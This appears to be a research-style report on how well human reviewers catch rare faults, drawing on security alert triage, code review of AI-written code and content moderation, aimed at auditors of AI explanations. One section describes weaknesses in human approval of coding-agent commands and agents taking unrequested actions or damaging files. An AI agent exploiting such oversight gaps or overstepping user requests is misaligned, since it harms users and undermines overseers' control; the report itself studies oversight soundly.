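Many auditors will read only the explanations that an automated check has flagged, and most of those flags will be false. Security analysts have worked this way for decades. It is supposed to cause what their field calls alert fatigue, in which people respond worse to alarms after long exposure to many, mostly false ones. Analysts widely describe the work as overwhelming, but there is less evidence that false alarms make them miss attacks.

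### From detector to analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock and usually with two to ten staff. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the route an alert takes. Detectors compare network activity with rules and produce an alert for each match. A central platform gathers the alerts, combines them with logs and background data, and raises an alarm. An analyst then decides whether the alarm is real, often using a written playbook, and closes it or passes it on.

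Security staff can fail to act on an alarm even when it is correct. In 2013 a detector at the American retailer Target picked up malware built to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

### How rare attacks swamp a good detector

Suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A million events then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless events, so the detector raises 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones:

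share of alarms that are true = 100 / (100 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used almost the same numbers for a medical test and then applied the argument to a small computer network. He assumed that the network logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 records in a million, or 0.002%. For two-thirds of the alarms to be true, even a detector that catches everything may wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000:

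0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001) ≈ 67%

The share of true alarms falls to 58% if the detector catches only 70% of the intrusions, but to 2% if it instead flags one harmless record in 1,000. When intrusions are this rare, whether a flag is worth following up depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

Axelsson also believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. He based this on research from control rooms in places such as power stations and steel mills, because he had no experiments on security staff. The arithmetic holds for any audit, but his prediction that people would ignore the alarms still needed testing.

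### 115 million alerts at a research centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted 115.6 million alerts raised by the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap in the records in late 2020. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts raised after the gap by cause.

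| Cause of alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

By then the centre was dealing with 45% of alerts by automatically blocking their sources. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or more than 1,500 each even if all nine worked every day.

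Even the 0.01% figure overstates how common successful attacks were. All 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database. An audit team could similarly overestimate how many agent runs were faulty if one bad run set off hundreds of flags, so it should count faulty runs as well as flags.

The database break-in began at night, and an analyst responded almost three and a half hours after the first alert. In another of the three attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000. The centre still caught it through that alert because staff had written a rule for this behaviour after an earlier incident.

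Users or other sources discovered four of the 11 successful attacks in the full period without help from the network alerts, so fewer false alarms would not have made those four easier to find. The centre also lets researchers connect from all over the world, which makes attacks harder to pick out than on a closed company network. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often analysts dismissed a real alert, so their data show how many false alarms there were but not how they affected analysts' judgement.

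### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven centres. One interviewee said that 99% of the alarms were false positives and that analysts had to look at them anyway. But when the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, they found that most of these alarms were correct. For example, a rule might detect outdated versions of Java on systems that the company knowingly keeps running. Analysts call this a benign trigger, which is a correct alarm about something the organization has a legitimate reason for.

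Other alarms come from bad rules. One analyst's customer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. The same words are a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

A better rule would stop the table alarms, but the Java alarms will continue until someone records that the company has accepted the risk. Organizations often keep such records poorly. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang's data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the centre's own staff had set up to test the blocking system without documenting it.

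Auditors of AI agents will also see benign triggers. A monitor might correctly flag a trace in which an agent plans to delete a database, even though the user asked for the deletion. The auditor needs the user's instructions to dismiss the flag, and a monitor that analyzes the trace more accurately won't provide them.

Pressure from customers can also make analysts more willing to raise alarms. Some interviewees at firms that monitor other companies' networks said that analysts forwarded many doubtful cases because a missed attack could bring fines or make them look incompetent. This caution is the opposite of the indifference that alert fatigue implies.

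### Slower decisions, but no clear rise in misses

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects performance. They recruited 52 people at a US university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location.

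One group had 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other had seven true and 43 false. Neither group knew the mix or received feedback.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (median) | 83% | 86% | 0.27, not significant |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | 0.56 |
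| Share of all decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% | – |

The effect size runs from 0, when neither group tends to score higher, to 1, when everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other.

The second row looks like a severe loss of accuracy, but the base rate can explain nearly all of it. The mean scores imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had kept its hit rate of 78% (the mean) and its false alarm rate, but judged the second group's alarms, the share of its escalations that were true would have been

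(7 × 0.78) / (7 × 0.78 + 43 × 0.28) ≈ 31%

That is close to the 33% the second group achieved. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more true alarms became better at dismissing false ones, but the result could have occurred without any difference in skill.

The evidence on hit rates is less reassuring than the medians suggest. The mean hit rate was 78% in the group with fewer false alarms and 69% in the group with more, and the effect size of 0.27 also favours the first group. With only 51 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. It also took less than an hour, so it can't show how months of false alarms affect analysts. The evidence that more false alarms slow people down is firmer. The group with more of them spent 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 in the other group, perhaps partly because false alarms take longer to check than true ones.

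Analysts may perform worse if real attacks were rare in their training. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people practised on sets of alarms where either 52% or 12% were real attacks, then judged a set where 32% were. Those who had seen more attacks in training caught more of them in the test and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks, so they had become better at telling real attacks from false alarms. New auditors may likewise need to practise on many faulty explanations before they start reviewing a stream with few.

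False reassurance from an AI has measurably reduced professional analysts' accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 analysts with and without a Microsoft product that judges suspicious emails. When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible reason, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without it. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the AI has cleared. But the analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of these attacks, and would have caught none under his proposal. In an audit for rare, serious faults, checking what the AI has cleared might well be worth the time.

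Surveys of how analysts feel can't replace measurements like these. Twelve of Alahmadi's 20 respondents agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, but their answers don't measure how many attacks they missed. Analysts can also report similar feelings while performing differently. Layman and Roden's two groups gave similar ratings for effort and frustration, although one took 40% longer. A security vendor's survey of exhausted analysts may help justify hiring more of them, but an audit team can't use it to calculate a hit rate.

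### Right verdicts with weak reasons

Audits often require reviewers to give reasons, on the assumption that someone who reached the right verdict can explain it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) in the German-speaking region. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six of their centre's real cases with their usual tools and write down why each was a true or false alarm.

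The 12 analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22. The researchers classed four of the six cases as false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. For a scheduled security scan, all 12 were right and eight could explain why, because the scanner's identity was enough to decide the case. For traffic that a firewall rule allowed for software developers, 11 were right but only one could explain why. Some admitted that it had just felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations.

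The analysts may have known more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per case, no reward for doing well and little practice at writing such explanations. The researchers were also fairly strict, rejecting answers such as "this is suspicious" or a copy of the alarm's name. Even the correct answers were not always obvious, since the paper lists one case as a false alarm but calls it a true one in a footnote.

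Still, the result is a problem for any audit that treats written reasons as proof of careful review. Of the 50 verdicts without a valid explanation, 38 were correct, so a team that threw out every poorly argued verdict would lose many good ones. The study can't show whether a good explanation makes a verdict more trustworthy, because the researchers never counted an explanation as correct when the verdict was wrong. The study also had no group that gave verdicts without reasons, so it is unclear whether writing reasons helped the analysts think or just took up their time.

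An audit team would do better to score verdicts and reasons separately. It could also ask for the log line that decided the case instead of a paragraph of justification. The three analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues rated highest compared several log fields and checked them against the centre's database of machines. A second reviewer can verify a log line, whereas "Suspected Botnet", which one analyst gave as a reason, only repeats the alarm. People's explanations of their own decisions can be unfaithful, just as a model's can.

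### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents have added a new kind of alarm. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

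If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

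If the testers rejected ordinary requests as often as real users do, about 3% of the time, their d′ was roughly 0.8, similar to that of the crowd workers looking for missing steps. This estimate is loose because testers and users are different people and some of the users' rejections were surely justified. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret without the testers' false alarm rate, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a hit rate below 14% on obvious dangers is far worse than anything in the SOC experiments.

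Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved every action individually. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

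There were few requests, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so neither a flood of requests nor the rarity of bad ones can explain this. People may not have minded some of the extra actions.

The content of a request matters too. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had shown a command without its effects. Claude Code users are far more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans are easier to understand than commands, although users may also reject them for reasons of taste unrelated to safety.

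Approval rates also don't measure all the oversight users provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

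## How the size and speed of code review limit what reviewers find

Software teams usually have a second person read new code before adding it to a program. This practice, code review, is the closest parallel to auditing an internal explanation. A reviewer has to follow someone else's logic line by line, and often has to remember one line to see that another is wrong. AI models now write much of the code, so software companies have already had to decide what to do when machines produce more than their staff can read carefully.

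### What a reviewer does

A programmer saves work in small bundles called commits. When a task is done, the programmer submits the commits as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared program. A colleague compares the old and new versions of each file, comments on particular lines, and either asks for changes or approves the request so the team can merge it. Automated tests usually run as well.

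Reviewers can easily miss a fault in a line that looks fine by itself. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment with planted bugs, used a shop program that, according to its documentation, gave a 10% discount to customers at levels 2 to 4. The code gave the discount only to customers above level 2. To find the fault, a reviewer has to compare the code with the description, much as an auditor compares an agent's report with its log.

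### Lines per hour and per session

Michael Fagan formalized code inspection in 1976, as Monperrus notes in *The End of Code Review* (2026). Formal inspections involved meetings and printouts, but most teams have since moved to lighter reviews on screen. The best-known figures on review speed come from a study of these lighter reviews at Cisco.

Jason Cohen, who ran the study, founded SmartBear, which sold the review software Cisco's developers were using. He told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that 50 developers did 2,500 reviews on 3.2 million lines of production code over ten months. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, he recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. He puts the top speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400, a reviewer has nine seconds for each line. He concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines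 an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Cohen also advises stopping after an hour, but his argument for this is weak. He combines a maximum of 400 lines with a top speed of 400 lines an hour. Reviewing 400 lines within that speed limit takes at least an hour, so the two limits don't justify a one-hour maximum. Dr. Dobb's, in a review of Cohen's book, attributes the drop after an hour to tiredness. That may be right for code, although the English mammogram readers worked for about two hours with little or no drop in the cancers they detected.

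The larger problem is that the study measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. This is not a hit rate, because it also depends on how many defects the code contained:

defects found per 1,000 lines = defects present per 1,000 lines × hit rate

A reviewer who finds 15 of 25 defects in 1,000 lines has a lower hit rate (60%) than one who finds 8 of 10 in the same number of lines (80%), but nearly twice the defect density, which counts only the defects found. According to advice based on the Cisco study, reviewers who keep to its limits will find 70% to 90% of defects. Density can't support that claim without a count of the defects they missed.

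Defect density and review speed may also be linked for reasons other than haste. A reviewer who finds many defects has to stop and write them up, which slows the review. Routine code can be quick to read and nearly free of defects, and large changes may contain more of it. Cohen's limits are sensible warnings against rushing, but an audit team can't use them to predict how many faults its auditors will catch at a given speed.

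### Two planted bugs

*First Come First Served* does provide a hit rate. Its 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change as they normally would, without knowing that it contained two planted bugs. The bugs were the discount error and a missing instruction that made the program apply a second surcharge to British orders.

The participants caught 102 of a possible 212 bugs (48%), and 30 people found neither. Finding one bug barely predicted finding the other, since 26 people found both and about 25 would have done so if the two were unrelated. Experience with reviewing or the programming language did not reliably help.

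People who spent longer on the review were not detectably more successful either. But the researchers had excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes, so the result doesn't show that skimming is harmless. They also scored hits but not false alarms, so d′ can't be calculated.

File order mattered for at least one of the bugs. About half the participants saw the file with the discount bug first and the file with the shipping bug last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

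| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug is statistically clear. About three-quarters of the participants thought position hadn't affected whether they found the bugs, so an audit team can't count on reviewers to notice the effect themselves.

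The same paper examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects on GitHub. People had commented on only 12% of them. Within a pull request, later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines. As *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out, comments measure how active reviewers are, not how effective they are. The planted-bug results make it more likely that later files received fewer comments partly because reviewers missed faults in them.

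File order may partly explain Cohen's results on size, since a larger change has more files near the end. A direct test would be to plant the same bug in short and long changes and compare how often reviewers find it. Auditors may also read the last steps of a long trace less carefully than the first. A team could vary the order of separate log files from one auditor to the next, but an argument only makes sense in the order it was written.

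### When AI doubles the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records from 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
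| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This looks like a limit on how much people can read carefully, although reviewers may also have had less to add once an AI had commented. The problem was probably the number of changes rather than their size, since 61 lines is well below Cohen's 200.

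Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely than usual to need a bug fix within two weeks, after He and colleagues adjusted for how busy those developers were. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that slower damage remains possible.

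Review seems to have held up better across a much larger group of firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using records from an analytics company. Their November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main results for coding agents:

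| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labour spent on review | +43% |
| Labour spent on coding | −23% |
| Completed tasks | +14% (borderline) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading these figures. He now thinks reviewers are putting more effort into reading. Labour spent on review rose only about as fast as the number of lines (1.43 / 1.44 ≈ 1), so the work per line seems roughly unchanged. The extra time to approval includes waiting as well as reading.

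Firms may struggle to keep adding reviewers. People already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews, compared with the 17% expected under random assignment. New employees and new auditors would need time to gain that familiarity.

The estimate for completed tasks is also unsettled. In the August version of the paper, which covered a somewhat different set of firms, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12%. By November, their central estimate was slightly above 12%.

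In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an even wider gap between writing code and finishing software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that using every generation of AI tool raised commits by 180%, but releases of new software versions by only 30%. Total use of new apps did not increase in any of the four marketplaces they examined.

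Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work later in the process, including review. They inferred this from how the gains shrank at each stage and did not measure review itself, so other causes of release delays could explain part of the gap. Chen and Stratton's approval times are more direct evidence that review is slowing firms down.

People who direct many agents at once seem to receive the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but less than 30% of the pull requests from people directing many agents. The rate for these people was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

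### Why steady quality doesn't prove careful reading

On the optimistic reading, review expanded to handle more code, some of it worse than before, and reviewers sent enough back that users reported no increase in bugs. Review labour and comments grew at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which supports this reading. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for data on outages.

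He's company is harder to fit to this account, because human comments became much less common there and reversions still did not rise. Yet a fall in careful reading might change the number of escaped faults surprisingly little. Suppose that reviewers who write comments catch 48% of faults, as in the planted-bug experiment, that silent approvals catch none, and that faults are spread evenly over all changes. Then

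share of faults that reviewers miss = 1 − (share of changes with a comment × hit rate)

When the share of changes with a comment falls from 39% to 21%, the share of faults missed rises from about 81% to 90%. The relative increase is only about a tenth because reviewers were already missing most faults. An AI reviewer that caught one in ten of the faults reviewers missed would offset this increase. Even without one, an increase this small might not show up in reversions, which are a crude measure of quality.

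Automated tests could hide a decline in human review in the same way, by catching faults that reviewers would otherwise have found. Neither firm-level study separates the contribution of tests from that of people. The companies in both studies also used AI reviewers. These now check most pull requests at He's company, and 79% of Chen and Stratton's firms had adopted them, although people still did most of the reviewing there.

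AI review creates some extra work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The results did not support the idea that using AI removes the difficulty of reviewing large volumes of code.

Other problems may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within two weeks, but a fault in rarely used code can stay hidden for much longer. If total use of new apps is flat, as Demirer and colleagues found, people also have fewer chances to run into the bugs in each one. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) does report declining quality and more incidents, but Faros is a vendor, so its claims deserve less weight than those of the two academic studies.

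Reviewers may also understand less of what they approve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports an industry survey in which only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains why the worry is still reasonable. Programmers who don't understand a system usually find out because they can't write working code for it, but a reviewer can approve an AI's change that has passed its tests without discovering that they don't understand the system.

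The optimistic reading seems right about effort at many firms, because people did spend more hours on review. But none of these studies measured whether reviewers still caught the same share of faults.

### Five hundred open pull requests

Some projects can't move staff from coding to review because most of the code comes from strangers. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine he helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 pull requests in under three hours.

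Lamb used to believe that anyone who had taken the trouble to write a contribution deserved a proper review. That stopped working when a short prompt to an AI could produce a change that took far longer to read than to create. The maintainers responded with new rules:

- Contributors without permission to edit the project directly may have only three pull requests open at a time.
- Agents may submit pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
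- Maintainers more readily close requests from prolific accounts that ignore review comments or answer with unedited AI text.
- Contributors run the automated tests on their own GitHub allowance. Tests had been waiting more than seven hours to start on some days, and the change cut this to minutes.

Lamb also began to send more work back, including requests that other maintainers had already approved. He suspects that some of those maintainers had relied entirely on an AI reviewer's approval. In one case, he asked for a clearer demonstration of a change in behaviour, and more than 1,200 lines of tests and code shrank to 191. Under Cohen's limits, the original would have taken at least three sessions to review, while the shorter version would take one.

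The number of open requests was still climbing in December, so the new rules had not solved the problem. Lamb also gives no figures for faults before and after the rules. But the rules move some of the work back to the people who cause it, and an audit team could try something similar by requiring developers to submit shorter reports.

Asking for a shorter explanation of what a model did may just produce one that leaves more out. This risk doesn't arise with code. The 191 lines were everything DataFusion added to its program, so a reviewer could see the whole change.

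Monperrus would go further and end routine human code review. He argues that agents can serve all its purposes more cheaply, and that requiring people to review agents' code neither provides real assurance nor keeps up with the volume. Lamb disagrees because he still sees AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem. Even if Monperrus is right about software, his argument is weaker for audits, where the purpose is often to have someone other than an AI check what an AI has done.

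### What happens after a mistake

Code gets a second test when it runs. If a reviewer approves the faulty discount rule, a customer at level 2 will eventually complain, and the team can restore the previous version. Reviewers can learn from such cases, and researchers can use them to estimate how many faults reviewers missed.

Users test software just by using it, but explanations seldom get this kind of outside check. If an auditor accepts a false account of why a model gave an answer, nothing crashes to reveal the mistake. Logs and reruns of the model can provide a check, but only if someone decides to use them. A decision based on the explanation, such as releasing a model, may also be much harder to reverse than a code merge.

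Code review's record is therefore a poor guide to how much careful reading auditors can skip. He's company could halve the share of changes that received a human comment and still look for signs of trouble in how often changes were reverted. If auditors cut back in the same way, the only change in their records might be fewer flags, which would look the same as if there were fewer faults.

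## What content moderation shows about speed, error and disagreement

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules. Like auditors, they judge what someone else has written, and often the only sign of a mistake is a complaint. Large platforms in the European Union must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, which provides figures on millions of contested judgements. Researchers have also asked several people to judge the same posts, and these people often disagree.

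### A queue, a rulebook and a score

Posts reach a moderator after software flags them or a user reports them. They typically wait for review because moderators are in short supply, according to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The moderator compares each post with the platform's rules, then leaves it up, removes it or limits its reach. The technology magazine Input reported that Facebook's rules changed constantly.

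Managers track both speed and quality. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the professional association TSPA, defines handling time as the time taken to review and decide on one item. Companies often monitor the share of cases that exceed a target time. To measure quality, someone rechecks a sample of each moderator's decisions. Input reported that Facebook moderators could make only four or five mistakes a month, a 2% failure rate, and that the people rechecking them were fellow moderators with above-average scores. The journalist Casey Newton found that moderators in Phoenix could be fired for a handful of errors a week.

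Input's figures imply a sample of 200 to 250 decisions a month, which is small for judging one person. A moderator with a true error rate of 2% would average 4.5 mistakes in 225 decisions but make more than five in about 30% of months by chance alone.

### Fifteen to twenty seconds per item

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, interviewed moderators in India and watched some of them work through screen-sharing. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports Chatterjee's finding that they routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each. Platforms tend to publish turnaround times rather than review time per item. Meta (2025), in its EU report on Facebook for the first half of that year, gives a median of 9.2 hours to act on a user's notice of illegal content, including any time the notice spent waiting.

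Chatterjee saw moderators choose cases they could decide quickly and leave the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. She concludes that the pressure to work quickly leads moderators to leave harmful posts online and remove harmless ones. That is plausible, but the university's account gives no error rates.

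There is little direct evidence that faster targets reduce moderators' accuracy, and little evidence about long exposure to disturbing material. None of the moderation studies described here gave people different time targets and compared their mistakes. The closest is *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), in which online workers rated how misleading news items were. Those who searched for evidence or reviewed it agreed on a clear verdict for many more items than those who did neither. This suggests that more work on each item helps, but the study compared different tasks rather than different time limits.

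Chatterjee's observations still suggest that an hourly target would encourage auditors to pass doubtful cases, because they usually have to justify a flag but not a pass.

### Near-perfect accuracy

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for automated moderation. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Act has no equivalent requirement for human decisions. X uses appeals and reversals as its indicator of error for people and software together. Meta audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions but leaves the results out of its Facebook report. The public therefore has no separate error rate for these companies' human moderators.

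The figures for automated systems are hard to interpret too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them from the first reports to use a common EU template, which cover the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the hit rate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
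|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube reported almost 99% accuracy for a system that caught about one violation in 700. If a platform's three figures all describe the same set of items, they also reveal what share p of those items broke the rules:

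1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets counts missed violations and the second counts false alarms. For YouTube, p is about 1.1%, so software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. For TikTok, p is about 96%, which suggests that the two companies tested their systems on very different material. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate.

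Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% in the new template for the second half. A tenfold rise in errors within six months is less likely than a change in what the company counted. Comparable figures would have been useful because TikTok was also cutting staff. Drecksler (2026) reports that the number of TikTok moderators in the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

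Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. That figure is a percentage of the hundreds of billions of items people post there each quarter, so it doesn't show what share of the removals was wrong.

### Why appeals exaggerate the error rate

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals, and restored 786,034 items after complaints. The percentages below, calculated from Meta's counts, are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

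| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Complaints that led to restoration | Restored after complaint, as a share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| All reasons | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

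Facebook restored a smaller share of its cybersecurity removals than of its bullying removals, although the cybersecurity removals look very inaccurate if we count only the ones users contested. People mostly complain when they think the platform is wrong, so errors are much more common among contested decisions than among decisions in general. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and that users contest 40% of the wrong ones but only 4% of the correct ones. They would then contest 20 wrong removals and 38 correct ones. A perfect second review would reverse 34% of the contested removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

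The last column has the opposite weakness, because many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes never complain. Meta also warns that not every restored post had been removed by mistake. Meta's own indicator, the share of automated actions that it later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook content, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

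Complaints succeeded less often in the two categories where people made most of the removals. This might mean people make fewer mistakes than software, but a second reviewer may also be more inclined to uphold a colleague's judgement about bullying than a program's judgement about nudity.

Reversal rates are similar across the EU. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with a range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN.

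Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, while Maynard finds that 85.5% of decisions went against platforms in the second half. Default decisions may explain much of the difference. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions, and in 72% of them the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When the centre could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Including the defaults would raise that to 88%.

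Facebook reported carrying out the independent body's decision in only 32% of disputes, so even an independent ruling doesn't always settle them. Two reviewers can apply the same rules to the same post and still disagree about whether it should stay up.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when most items are sound. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 explanations and each flags ten, but they flag only four in common. Their raw agreement is 88%, because both flagged four explanations and both passed 84, but they agree on only four of the 16 that at least one of them flagged.

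| | Second auditor flags | Second auditor passes |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor flags | 4 | 6 |
| First auditor passes | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 of the 100. But two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on about 82, because they would both pass most items. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the auditors fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

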